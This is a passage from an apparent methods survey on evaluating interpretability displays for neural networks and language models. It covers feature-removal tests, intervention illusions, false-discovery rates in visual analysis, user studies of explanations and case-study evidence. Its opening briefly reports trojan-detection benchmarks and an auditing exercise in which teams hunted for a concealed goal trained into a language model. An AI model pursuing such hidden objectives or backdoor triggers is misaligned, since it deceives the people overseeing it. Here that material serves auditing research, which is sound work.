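In some ways this was easier than real debugging. Participants knew that a trigger existed and chose from options that included the right answer, and Casper and colleagues note that networks learn planted associations unusually strongly. The network learned the object triggers less strongly. They made it give the wrong answer in only 31% to 43% of test images, compared with at least 82% for the other triggers, so a tool that missed the fork may have done so because the effect was weak. There were also only twelve trojans, so testing another twelve could change the ranking of the methods.

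The results cover only the tools of 2023 and one image classifier. Marks and colleagues extended the idea to language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using SAEs among other methods. The fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. This task was more realistic because the teams had no list of options to choose from, but they could combine methods, so it is harder to tell how much any one display contributed.

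### Testing a prediction by changing a feature

Nobody planted a plant group in Gemma, so the evaluator has no answer key for the map. An intervention can still test one consequence of the viewer's claim. If $G$ is the set of sixty features, the evaluator can remove their contribution from an activation:

$$x' = x-\sum_{i\in G} z_i\,d_i.$$

Subtracting from the original $x$, instead of passing on the SAE's reconstruction, keeps the SAE's own errors out of the comparison.

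The viewer first has to predict the effect of removing the group, using only the display. For example, the viewer might predict that Gemma will get worse at predicting plant words in gardening articles but will change little on the words in furniture catalogues. The evaluator then does the same removal with two kinds of control, sixty random features that are active about as often and as strongly on the same text, and sixty features for a similar topic, such as cooking.

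Suppose that removing the plant group raises the model's average error on plant words by 0.30, removing the cooking features raises it by 0.28, and removing random features raises it by 0.02. Then the plant and cooking groups probably both carry information about everyday topics in general, and "plants" is too narrow a label. With only the random features for comparison, the result would have looked like strong support for the viewer.

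The prediction also has to be made before anyone searches for a change that works. The RAVEL mask learns to select from 73,728 features, and with so many directions it can often build a useful edit from ones that mean nothing individually. That is probably why the random encoder scored 0.64. If the viewer names sixty features in advance and the predicted effect appears, that is better evidence about those features than a successful search would be.

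An effect may also depend on how one particular SAE divides the activations, which can vary with its random seed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of image data, addresses this by matching features across five SAEs that differ only in their seeds, with five random-decoder SAEs for comparison. An evaluator could likewise remove the matching plant features from a second SAE and check whether the effect is similar.

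### When an intervention works through another pathway

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect even if the model never uses the direction the researcher changed. Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023). A layer with two units is enough to show how this can happen.

Unit 1 is 1 for texts about plants and −1 for all others, but later layers don't use it. Unit 2 is 0 on every ordinary text, but the model would write about plants if it became positive. A researcher studies the direction $v=(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation along $v$ is 0.71 for plant texts and −0.71 for others, so $v$ appears to represent plants.

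The researcher takes a text about furniture, with activation (−1, 0), and raises its component along $v$ to the plant value:

$$(-1,0)+1.41\,v=(0,1).$$

Unit 2 is now 1, and the model writes about plants. The intervention has changed a part of $v$ that can affect the output but never varies on ordinary text. Since the part that does vary has no effect, the experiment seems to confirm that the model uses $v$ even though it normally doesn't.

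Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. Suppose that both units are 1 for plant texts and −1 for others, and only unit 2 affects later layers. The direction $v$ is then a reasonable description of where the plant signal is, although its unit 1 component has no effect. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their interventions.

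Both sides are partly right, and a further experiment can distinguish the two cases. The researcher swaps only the value of unit 2, the part that later layers read, between a furniture text and a plant text. In the first network, this replaces 0 with 0 and nothing changes. In the second, it replaces −1 with 1, and the model writes about plants. The part that later layers read is harder to isolate in a deep network because it can depend on the input. The researcher can at least check whether the edit pushes later units to values they never take on ordinary text, as it did with unit 2.

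Curved structure makes such unnatural values more likely. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if a property lies on a curve, changing one feature moves the activation in a straight line, off the curve. When they instead moved Llama's activations from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. The endpoints of that edit come from real text, so it is a better model for testing the plant group than turning up a single feature until the output changes.

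## Counting what users get right when they explore and decide

An intervention can show that Gemma uses the plant group, but not that the map helps anyone. To test whether it helps, an evaluator has to give people the map and score what they do with it. The evaluator can count how many of the conclusions they draw from it are true, or compare their success at a task with that of people who did the same task without the map.

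### How often people's findings are false

Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, asked people to explore invented data in which the researchers knew every real relationship. One dataset described people's sleep with ten attributes, such as stress level and hours slept, and another described shoppers with twelve, according to Garg and Wang's (2022) course slides, *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*. The researchers planted half as many relationships as there were attributes, so five of the 45 possible pairs in the sleep data were related. The other attributes varied independently.

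Participants practised on a third dataset, then used a tool that drew charts of whichever attributes they chose and let them filter the records. The researchers asked them to report any reliable observations. They talked aloud while an eye tracker followed their gaze, then watched a recording of the session and explained what they had meant. On average, each person reported 5.5 insights and made another 22 comparisons without reporting anything, probably because nothing looked interesting.

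To check an insight, the researchers turned it into a testable statement. For example, one participant thought that people over 55 slept less on average than younger people. This became a claim about two means, with the null hypothesis that they were equal. Other insights were about spread, the shape of a distribution, rankings or correlations. For correlations, the researchers could read the answer from the model that generated the data. For all other insights, they generated 100 million new records from the same model and tested the statement on those, which left almost no sampling noise.

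Over 60% of the insights were false, and most of the errors were reports of patterns that did not exist. In the course slides, a student reviewer remarks that neither a background in statistics nor experience with charts was significantly related to accuracy, at least among these fairly inexperienced participants.

### The arithmetic of many looks

Someone who looks at enough noise will eventually see a pattern in it. If each look has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten looks is

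$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 0.40.$$

The chance of at least one false alarm in 27 looks, about the number each participant made, would be 75% if the looks were independent. Looks at a single map are not independent, because neighbouring patches share points, and this usually lowers the chance. The expected number of false alarms is still 0.5 for every ten looks.

The share of findings that are false can also differ from the false-alarm rate. Suppose someone checks all 45 pairs in the sleep data and notices all five real relationships. A 5% false-alarm rate on the other 40 pairs adds two false findings, so two of the seven findings (29%) are false. For 60% to be false, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 19%. Participants did not check every pair, and many of their insights were not about correlations, but the example suggests they accepted weaker patterns than a standard test would.

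### Testing a finding on new data or on the same data

Zgraggen and colleagues compared ways of confirming an insight after someone had reported it. The obvious way is to test it on new data, which the researchers could generate from the same model. Their alternative uses the original data but counts every comparison the person made, including those they did not report. Garg and Wang give the following false discovery rates, meaning the share of accepted findings that were false:

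| Procedure | False discovery rate |
|---|---|
| No test | over 60% |
| Ordinary test on the same data | 11% |
| Test on new data | 4.6% |
| Test on the same data, corrected for all comparisons | 6% |

The correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05,$$

and accepts the first $k$ findings. Suppose a participant reports five insights, with p-values of 0.001, 0.003, 0.005, 0.02 and 0.04, and has made 22 other comparisons with p-values above 0.05. If the evaluator counts only the five reports, $m=5$ and all five pass. With all 27 comparisons, the first three thresholds are 0.0019, 0.0037 and 0.0056, so the first three insights pass. The fourth and fifth fail because their thresholds are 0.0074 and 0.0093.

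The 11% in the table shows that most of the false insights were patterns too weak to pass a single ordinary test, so repeated looking was not the main cause of the errors. Suppose 60 of 100 reported patterns are false. Even if all 40 true ones pass the ordinary test, a false discovery rate of 11% means that only about five false ones pass. The test must therefore have rejected at least 55 of the 60, with no correction for the number of looks.

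The corrected test needs no new data, but it does require knowing which comparisons the viewer made. In this study, that meant going through recordings and eye-tracking data by hand. A tool could log what appears on the screen with much less work, but the log wouldn't show which patterns the viewer considered and dismissed.

### Incentives, uncertainty and prior beliefs

Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Odds and Insights*, object that a rate of 60% is hard to judge because the participants had no reason to be cautious. They may have thought that their job was to find as many patterns as possible. If a true finding gains $G$ and a false one costs $L$, it pays to report a pattern whenever the probability that it is true exceeds

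$$\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

An engineer who loses one hour on each false lead and saves nine hours on each true one should follow any lead with more than a 10% chance of being right. A display whose patterns are false 60% of the time could be very useful to that engineer, but it would be a poor basis for a published claim about how a network works.

Sarma and colleagues also point out that the charts did not show uncertainty. In their own online experiment, each participant played a manager deciding which sales regions were profitable on average. The screen showed 12, 16 or 20 regions at once, with data from only 20 of the 200 stores in each. Participants' pay depended on the quality of their decisions. Some participants saw the individual stores as points, while others saw an interval around the average or a curve showing how probable different averages were.

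The researchers compared these decisions with two statistical strategies, separate tests with no correction and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. People who saw the uncertainty as intervals or curves did better on average than the uncorrected tests but worse than Benjamini–Hochberg. Those who saw only the points did worse than both strategies, despite the incentives.

A more focused question may also reduce errors. Sarma and colleagues cite a study by Battle and Heer in which people used the charting program Tableau to answer specific questions, such as which part of an aircraft gets damaged most. At most 25% of the answers were wrong. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 60%, because it is a share of all answers, not only of claimed discoveries, and the participants may have been more skilled.

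Stating a belief before seeing the data is another possible safeguard. In *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023), some participants first drew the relationship they expected, for instance between a programmer's income and free time. They set the slope of a line and used a slider to show how unsure they were. Then they saw a scatterplot, which was sometimes misleading, and described the relationship they thought had produced it. They made 21% more correct inferences and 12% fewer false discoveries than people who gave their beliefs only afterwards. Highlighting contrary evidence and the sample's uncertainty in the display did not significantly improve the results further.

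The benefit may depend on starting with sensible beliefs. The questions tested common knowledge, and the researchers drew on 40 other people's expectations to set up the true relationships, so participants who relied on their own expectations would often have been right. Few people have reliable expectations about where an SAE's plant features should lie, so the exercise might help less with a feature map. Writing down a prediction would still stop viewers from choosing a claim to fit whatever the map shows.

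### What carries over to feature maps

All of these studies used ordinary charts of records about people, shops or companies. A finding from such data is usually false because it holds in a small sample but not in the process that produced the sample. The plant map shows every feature of one SAE rather than a small sample, so a false conclusion about it is more likely to come from the layout, the labels or the training text. The 60% figure is therefore not an estimate for feature maps, where the share of false conclusions could be higher or lower.

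Unreported looks are a problem for maps too. A viewer who hovers over forty patches and reports only the plant group has made forty comparisons. Viewers of a map also have trouble seeing how strong a pattern is, as people did with the plain points in Sarma and colleagues' experiment. A map could fade every point whose neighbours on the page are not its neighbours in the original space. This would plausibly make viewers more careful, but a study would have to test it on maps.

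Holding back data is harder with a feature map than with a table of customer records. Savvides, Henelius and colleagues (2019) explain in *Significance of Patterns in Data Visualisations* that an analyst can form a hypothesis on one part of the data and test it on the other if the two parts are independent, given the process that generated them. If the data can't be split like this, as with many time series and networks, the analyst has to choose the tests before looking at the data.

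They also propose a correction for an analyst who looks at one view after another. After correcting for the number of patterns tested within view $t$, it multiplies every p-value from that view by $2^t$. A p-value of 0.001 becomes 0.002 in the first view, 0.032 in the fifth and 1 in the tenth. The total chance of a false finding stays below the chosen threshold however many views the analyst opens, but patterns found in later views must be extremely strong to count. On the plant map, each new layout or colouring would be another view.

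An evaluator of the plant map can hold back either text or features. Documents that nobody used when writing the labels can test those labels, but not whether the directions are close together.

To test closeness, the evaluator holds back a random half of the features before anyone sees a map, and runs UMAP on the other 8,192. The viewer finds the plant patch, which now contains about thirty features, and the evaluator averages their directions. Suppose 100 of the held-back features have plant labels. Among the 100 held-back features closest to the average direction, about 1.2 would have plant labels by chance. If 25 did, the patch would not be just a chance grouping.

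The two halves are not fully independent, because one SAE learned all the features together to reconstruct the same activations. The test protects against a viewer picking the best-looking patch, but the evaluator would still have to look for the group in SAEs trained from other seeds.

### Explanations that convince people of wrong answers

True conclusions may still not help with a particular job, so some researchers have measured how well people do a task when given an explanation. The main examples below, from 2020 to 2022, tested heatmaps and other explanations of image classifiers, and charts that explain models of tabular data. None tested SAE maps or dashboards, so their methods are more useful here than their scores.

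*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) tested four ways of explaining an image classifier's predictions, using 950 participants in 19 experiments of 50 people each. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps of the image regions that were important to the prediction. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the image to typical patches from the training photographs. Most experiments used photographs of bird species that few participants could have identified on their own, and the screen did not show the species names.

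In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions about birds and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. If half the predictions were correct, someone who answered like this would be right only 52.6% of the time. With the other three methods, participants accepted between 54% and 63% of the incorrect predictions.

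Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions even when the predictions are wrong. The experiment can't show how much of the trust came from the explanations, because no group judged the predictions without them. The researchers compared the results with guessing instead, reasoning that participants with neither an explanation nor a species name would have no basis for an answer. That comparison makes sense for measuring accuracy, but people might accept a computer's answer about two thirds of the time even with no explanation.

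The other task was harder to pass by simply agreeing with what was shown. Participants saw explanations for four possible answers to the same image and had to choose the correct answer. With Grad-CAM on birds, they scored 71.2% when the model's prediction was correct and 26.4% when it was wrong. Guessing would give 25%. They could mostly recognise the explanation of the model's prediction, but this did not help when the model was wrong and they needed to notice the mistake.

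People still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones. After learning their scores, they rated their understanding of the method lower, and several said they had expected to do better.

### Comparing explanations with no explanation and with a sham

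Colin, Fel and colleagues included the missing comparison group in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). They recruited 1,150 people online and tested whether heatmaps taught them to predict a classifier's answers. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. The heatmaps appeared only during study, so they could not give away the answers during the test.

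One group saw no explanations. Another saw a sham explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the image that naturally catch the eye, computed without the classifier. The sham controlled for the possibility that people paid more attention simply because they had something extra to look at. Six other groups each saw a different kind of real heatmap.

The researchers used three tasks. The first classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which is difficult for people without training. The third often confused two species of fox. For the animals, half of the images were ones that the classifier got wrong, so people who relied on their own knowledge would do badly. These are the average scores over the three tests for four of the eight groups:

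| Task | No explanation | Sham | Grad-CAM | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62% | 59% | 82% | 66% |
| Leaves | 75% | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Foxes | 60% | 56% | 54% | 60% |

Grad-CAM helped a great deal with the huskies, where highlighting the snow revealed the rule. Plain gradients did not help significantly there, but they had the best result on the leaves. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. An evaluator who had run only the husky task would have recommended Grad-CAM for general use. Colin and colleagues suggest that an uninformative explanation is worse than none, but the evidence for this is weak, because on the leaves the sham group did slightly better than the group without explanations.

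They think heatmaps fail on the foxes because a heatmap shows which part of the image the classifier uses, but not what it detects there. Knowing that the ears matter doesn't help much if both species have similar ears and the classifier responds to some detail of their shape. They also found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This supports their explanation, which is reasonable but rests on only three tasks.

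They also checked whether a computed score could have predicted the results. The score measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when the pixels that a heatmap marks as important are removed. It did not predict which heatmaps helped people, and some of the least useful methods had the best scores.

### Professionals misreading familiar tools

People hired online for a few minutes may take less care than professionals. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied eleven data scientists at a large technology company, using two tools of a kind they might use at work. One tool draws a separate curve for each input's effect on the prediction, and the other, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The researchers gave the participants a model that predicts whether someone has a high income, and asked questions designed to lead them to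 six problems.

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion. Four of the problems were flaws in the data, such as several names for the same type of employer, and the eleven participants noticed these 11 times out of a possible 44. The other two did not require spotting a flaw in a chart. One was whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, and ten people recognised that it might not.

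They were still confident, and rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The researchers had created one of the flaws by changing the age of some high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart. One participant wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. The study had no group without the tools, so it can't show whether the charts helped or harmed, but it does show that professionals can see a flaw in a chart and still decide that it makes sense.

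A survey of 197 data scientists then tested how much people's trust depended on what the charts showed. About half saw correct charts. The rest saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, so they were paying some attention to the content. But they found the explanations just as reasonable as the other group did and were just as willing to put the model into use. Across the whole survey, about two thirds of people rated the model highly for readiness.

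### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test of the plant map starts with a task that someone might need to do. The evaluator could insert faults into a language model, as Casper and colleagues inserted triggers into an image classifier, and ask engineers to find each fault's cause. In one case, the model might give bad watering advice because one of its features fails to distinguish succulents from ferns. Some cases should have no fault in the part of the model that the engineers can inspect, so that engineers who report a fault every time lose marks.

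The baseline group should use the best alternative engineers already have. For the map, that means a search box over the same feature labels, with the same dashboards and the freedom to try prompts on the model. If the baseline group had no access to the features, any benefit might come from the dashboards and not from the map. The auditing exercise by Marks and colleagues had a similar problem, because the team that failed lacked more than one thing the others had.

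A third group could use a sham map, with the same labels at shuffled positions. If these engineers do as well as those with the real map, the real map's arrangement isn't helping. All three groups need the same total time, including time spent learning the tool, because a map that takes an hour to learn has to help enough to make up for that hour. The simplest design gives each engineer only one condition, as Colin and colleagues did, because someone who has already searched the labels for one fault will know more when they open the map for the next.

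The number of engineers matters as much as the choice of groups. Suppose engineers find the right cause 50% of the time with search and 65% of the time with the map. If each engineer works on one fault, the study needs about 166 engineers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If each works on six faults and the correlation between any two results from the same engineer is 0.2, it needs about 56 per group.

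Engineers should state how confident they are in each answer before they learn whether it is right. The Brier score is the average of $(c-o)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1 and $o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the map group is right 60% of the time and always 85% confident, it scores 0.30, while a search group that is right 58% of the time and always 65% confident scores 0.25. The map group found slightly more causes, but overconfidence would lead its members to act on too many wrong ones, so the evaluator should report accuracy and confidence separately alongside the Brier score.

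## What case studies, expert comments and satisfaction ratings can show

A fair comparison of the plant map with a search box could require more than a hundred engineers. People who build visual tools for machine learning usually publish a case study instead, which takes less work. It is an account of one or a few analyses that someone did with the tool. Many also include comments or ratings from people who tried it.

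### What 52 papers reported

*Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) reviews research on interactive displays for understanding and improving machine-learning models. A news article about the review, Stanford HAI's *Shortcomings of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023), gives the example of a scatterplot of items from online clothing shops, coloured by type of clothing. An expert who sees a few red dots in a purple group can check those items and correct any wrong labels.

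Subramonyam and Hullman collected 414 papers published between 2010 and 2022. They kept 76 whose authors presented an interactive display, explained how it could help someone change a model, stated their design goals and reported some evaluation. They then sampled 52 of these and spent two to three hours on each.

| Evidence in the paper | Papers (of 52) |
|---|---|
| A case study or usage scenario | 52 (100%) |
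| Users' opinions | 34 (65.4%) |
| The effect of an action on the modelling pipeline (the steps from preparing data to testing the model) | 19 (36.5%) |
| Measured user performance | 8 (15.4%) |

In 27 papers, someone acted on what the display showed, for instance by relabelling training data or adjusting a network's layers. In 15 of these papers, an expert took at least one of the actions. In the other 12, the authors took the actions themselves, in their own examples.

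Only 19 papers reported what an action did to the model, usually as a change in accuracy or error. Every paper in the sample could fairly be expected to report this, because Subramonyam and Hullman selected papers that promised some change to a model. The percentages are only a rough guide to the field, because the review was not comprehensive and the two researchers mostly read different papers.

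In several projects, the few experts who judged the tool had also helped to design it. Many authors used famous datasets and showed that their tool revealed patterns other people had already found there. This is a weak test of whether the tool would reveal an unknown pattern, because developers who know which pattern to expect can adjust the tool until that pattern appears.

### From one success to an average

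Subramonyam and Hullman describe a successful scenario as a kind of existence proof. It shows that a tool can help at least once. To show that the tool helps on average, researchers need many more cases and a comparison with what experts would do without it.

Suppose a map saves an engineer two hours on one question in ten and wastes twenty minutes on each of the other nine. Over ten questions it saves 120 minutes and wastes 180, so the engineer would be better off without it. But a developer who tries twenty questions has a 61% chance of finding at least two where the map helps. That is enough for a paper, since papers usually present between one and three examples.

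If papers reported the number of attempts, readers could see how selectively the case studies were chosen. Subramonyam and Hullman mention only one paper whose authors said they had explored many analyses before choosing which to describe. A few successes are also weak evidence, even with no failures. If a developer chooses three questions in advance and the map helps with all of them, the true success rate could still be as low as 37%, since that rate would produce three successes in a row about 5% of the time ($0.37^3\approx0.05$).

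### Two scenarios and twelve students

ConceptViz, the tool that positions SAE features by the wording of their labels, has a fairly typical evaluation. Li and colleagues describe two usage scenarios, in which two experts used it to investigate plants and superheroes, and a study with twelve students.

The scenarios include some real checks. The expert on plants suspected that feature 983 responded to the word "plant" as well as to the topic, typed in new text containing the word, and saw the expected activation. The expert then steered the model by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to its activations:

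$$x' = x + s\,d_i.$$

A positive strength $s$ increases the feature's influence, and a negative $s$ suppresses it. The prompt was the start of a sentence about walking into a beautiful garden. With a positive $s$, Gemma wrote mostly about plants. Without steering, it still wrote about the garden but mentioned fewer plants. With a negative $s$, it wrote about the surroundings and feelings instead.

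The typed text is evidence about which inputs activate the feature. The steering gives some support to the claim that the model uses the feature, because changing the feature affected the output as expected. However, the scenario describes steering on one prompt, with no random direction for comparison, and strong steering can have effects that never occur on ordinary text. Both checks also concern a single feature, so they don't show that plant features form a group in the model or that training produced such a group.

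The student study addresses the fourth claim, that the display helps someone. The participants studied computer science and had taken part in language-model research. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes looking for the one feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a topic of their choice. They then filled in a questionnaire, rating ten favourable statements such as "It is easy to use the system" from 1 to 5, and gave an interview. The average ratings for the tool's six components ranged from 4.42 to 4.58.

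Nobody disagreed with any statement, and only 4 of the 120 answers were neutral. Ratings this close to the top make it hard to tell an excellent component from a fairly good one. The gap between 4.42 and 4.58 is two points in total across twelve people. Politeness may also have raised the scores, since every statement was favourable and the people asking had built the tool.

The ratings show that these students liked ConceptViz and felt that it helped them. We can't tell whether it did, because Li and colleagues don't report how many participants found a suitable feature or how long this took. They write that one component significantly reduced the time needed to find features, but they base this on a participant's remark that it worked quickly.

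The guided task could have provided a real measurement. The researchers could have labelled a set of sentences by whether they expressed negative emotions, ranked the features by how well they separated the two groups, and scored each participant's choice against that ranking. For comparison, half of the participants could have used a plain search box instead of the map.

The comments are more informative than the ratings. One participant noticed that the map did not always separate features relevant to a query from irrelevant ones, and said that users sometimes had to try steering several times before they discovered anything meaningful. Given the second remark, the steering examples in the scenarios may have been among the better ones.

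### Comparing impressions of seven tools

Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026), in *NeuroViz*, also relied on participants' impressions, but they compared their tool with six others. NeuroViz animates the training of a small network. Green pulses travel forward as the network computes its answer, and red pulses travel back as the error signal passes from the output towards the input. The 31 participants, all graduate students who already knew how training works, explored each tool for five to seven minutes in random order. They then rated usability, mental workload and trust. These are the average scores for three of the tools:

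| Tool | Usability (0–100) | Workload (1–5, lower is better) | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | 81.0 | 1.68 | 4.20 |
| TensorFlow Playground | 77.8 | 1.75 | 3.93 |
| Netron | 59.8 | 2.38 | 3.63 |

NeuroViz scored significantly higher on usability than four of the tools it was compared with. One of these, Netron, displays a network's structure but doesn't show training, so we can learn little from its low scores about how best to animate training. TensorFlow Playground is an older tool that, like NeuroViz, trains small networks in a web browser, and none of the differences between the two tools' scores was significant.

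In their abstract, Sharma and Rawassizadeh report that over 70% of participants found training more transparent after seeing the visualisations. That was 19 of the 26 people who gave a clear answer. The question was about all the tools together, so the result can't be credited to NeuroViz.

The study did not test what participants had learned, which Sharma and Rawassizadeh leave to future work. Such a test could matter because the animation changes each weight after the red pulse reaches its neuron, whereas standard training software calculates the error signal for the whole network before changing all the weights together. A viewer who took the animation literally could misunderstand this order and still give the tool the highest rating for transparency. Researchers could check for this misunderstanding by asking viewers whether changing a weight in the last layer affects the error signal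 that earlier layers receive in the same step, which it does not in standard training.

Trust scores are also hard to interpret, because a high score is good only if the tool is reliable. The earlier studies of heatmaps and charts found that people often trust explanations that mislead them.

### What case studies do well

Case studies are popular partly because better tests are often impractical. *The Validity, Generalizability and Feasibility of Summative Evaluation Methods in Visual Analytics* (Khayat, Karimzadeh and colleagues, 2019) classified 182 evaluations in 82 papers from the 2017 and 2018 meetings of a visual analytics conference, and counted 67 case studies but only 14 tests of how well people performed. A performance test needs a clear goal, a way to score it and known right answers, and an expert exploring an unfamiliar model may have none of these. In a case study, the expert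 can work on a real problem and rely on their own knowledge in place of known answers. The result depends on the expert's judgement and on how the researchers interpret it.

Khayat and colleagues rank case studies below performance tests as evidence that a tool is useful. They rank opinion questionnaires lowest because satisfaction is only indirectly related to usefulness. A tool can be pleasant to use and still lack a function the job requires. The ranking depends on their own classification of risks, which they admit may be subjective, but the point about satisfaction doesn't depend on the ranking.

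They recommend counting the insights that users reach as well as describing them. Counts are easier to compare, but false insights inflate them unless someone checks each one, and most of the insights in Zgraggen and colleagues' study were false. Some tools have goals that are easy to measure. DeepEyes, for example, helps people design neural networks, and its developers judged it by inspecting whether it met their requirements. Khayat and colleagues point out that the developers could have compared the training time and accuracy of networks designed with DeepEyes with those of networks designed by trial and error.

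Case studies are most valuable when researchers don't yet know what to measure. In a design study, as Sedlmair and colleagues defined it in 2012, researchers analyse a real problem that experts face, build a display to help with it, validate the design and draw lessons for other designers. A controlled task is unlikely to reveal needs that its writer didn't anticipate. The NeuroViz participants could explore as they liked, and they asked for the network to stay visible while they changed settings and for help diagnosing training problems, neither of which a test score would have revealed.

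Shneiderman and Plaisant proposed long-term case studies in 2006, which follow experts as they use a tool in their own work. All twelve ConceptViz participants said they were willing to use the tool again. Unlike a single session, a long-term study could show whether they did, what they used it for and which parts they stopped using.

Subramonyam and Hullman accept exploratory studies of this kind but object when authors use them to draw general conclusions, such as that human knowledge improves models.

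### Predictions that could have failed

A single case is much stronger evidence if the viewer uses the display to make a prediction that would probably fail if their interpretation were wrong. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{interpretation right})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{interpretation wrong})}.$$

Multiplying the odds that the interpretation is right by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose the probability starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If an expert would find a right interpretation plausible 90% of the time and a wrong one 80% of the time, the ratio is 1.125, and the expert's approval raises the probability only to 22%. A surprising prediction might come true 80% of the time if the interpretation is right and 2% of the time if it is wrong. The ratio is then 40, and a success raises the probability to 91%.

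Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, 2019) made surprising predictions from a map of Inception V1, the image classifier used in many of the forced-choice studies. To make the map, they took one activation vector from each of a million images, laid the vectors out with UMAP and divided the layout into a grid. For each cell, they averaged the activations and drew a feature visualisation of the result.

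To compare two classes, they made another version in which an icon's horizontal position shows how much more its activation supports one class than the other. When comparing grey whales with great white sharks, they noticed an icon that seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching on a baseball. If the network used the same detector for both, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale might make the network classify it as a great white shark. It did, and with a larger baseball the network classified the photograph as a baseball.

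One altered photograph would have shown only that the effect was possible, so Carter and colleagues tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 ImageNet photographs of the original class. The patches produced the predicted class in about two out of five images, or one in two when the researchers used the most effective size and corner for each image. They also tried patches of random noise to check whether the real ones worked only by covering the whale.

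Two in five is a high success rate for such an odd prediction, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the map. It is good evidence that the network uses something the icons depict. A patch showing an everyday object that the map did not suggest would be a better control than noise, because it would test whether any conspicuous object can change the network's label from whale to shark.

The case is weaker evidence for the layout itself, because the horizontal position is a computed estimate of each activation's effect on the two classes, and a sorted list of icons might have suggested the same patches. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that a more systematic search would probably work better, that some comparisons suggested no patches, and that they tested only one model. One of their three main examples, adding noodles to a frying pan to make the network see a wok, was less effective.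 They attribute this to the noodle icons' position near the middle of the plot. If they are right, patches based on icons near the edges should generally work better.

### A method with a stated success rate

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested predictions about Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, by changing its internal activations. Their main display is the attribution graph, a diagram of the features active on one prompt, with arrows showing how they affect one another. The features come from a second network that imitates part of the model, so the graph is only a hypothesis about the model itself.

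For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph suggested that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. If so, replacing the Texas features with California features should change the answer to Sacramento, and it did. The team had labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the result. They would also have been unlikely to predict the exact city if their interpretation were wrong.

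In another case, the team studied a couplet in which Claude's second line ended in "rabbit". They had expected Claude to choose the rhyme only on reaching the end of that line, but the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break before it. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when the team intervened at the line break. Because the researchers did not expect to find planning, wishful thinking is less likely to explain the result. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the method may have missed the features.

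When Lindsey and colleagues intervene on a model, they hold the activations in certain layers at chosen values, which guarantees that some effects will match the graph. For this reason, they give most weight to changes in the model's output. Some swaps also needed a stronger intervention than others, and a prediction is easier to confirm if researchers can keep increasing the strength until the answer changes.

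Lindsey and colleagues also give a success rate, which most case studies leave out. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call their examples existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". The estimate is informal and "satisfying" is their own judgement, but it gives readers reason to expect the method to fail more often than it succeeds on a new prompt, when the successful cases alone would have suggested the opposite.

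They still consider qualitative investigations the best way to judge a method, just as scientists judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible. This standard is reasonable when others can check the discoveries by experiment, as with the Texas swap. It is much less convincing when a tool's main result is that experts feel they understand a model better.

### What to report

Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that authors report the datasets they used, any limits on scale, how long users need to learn the tool, where users got confused or failed, and every setting and how it was chosen. They also recommend reporting the model's performance before and after any change, and how much exploration it took to find the examples. They call these suggestions tentative because nobody has tested whether they improve research. The checklist below combines them with the practices that made the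 atlas and the attribution graphs more convincing, and shows what an invented case study of the plant map might report.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| How the authors chose the scenarios | They drew eight topics at random from a list of fifty before opening the map. |
| How many they tried | They tried all eight and allowed 30 minutes for each. |
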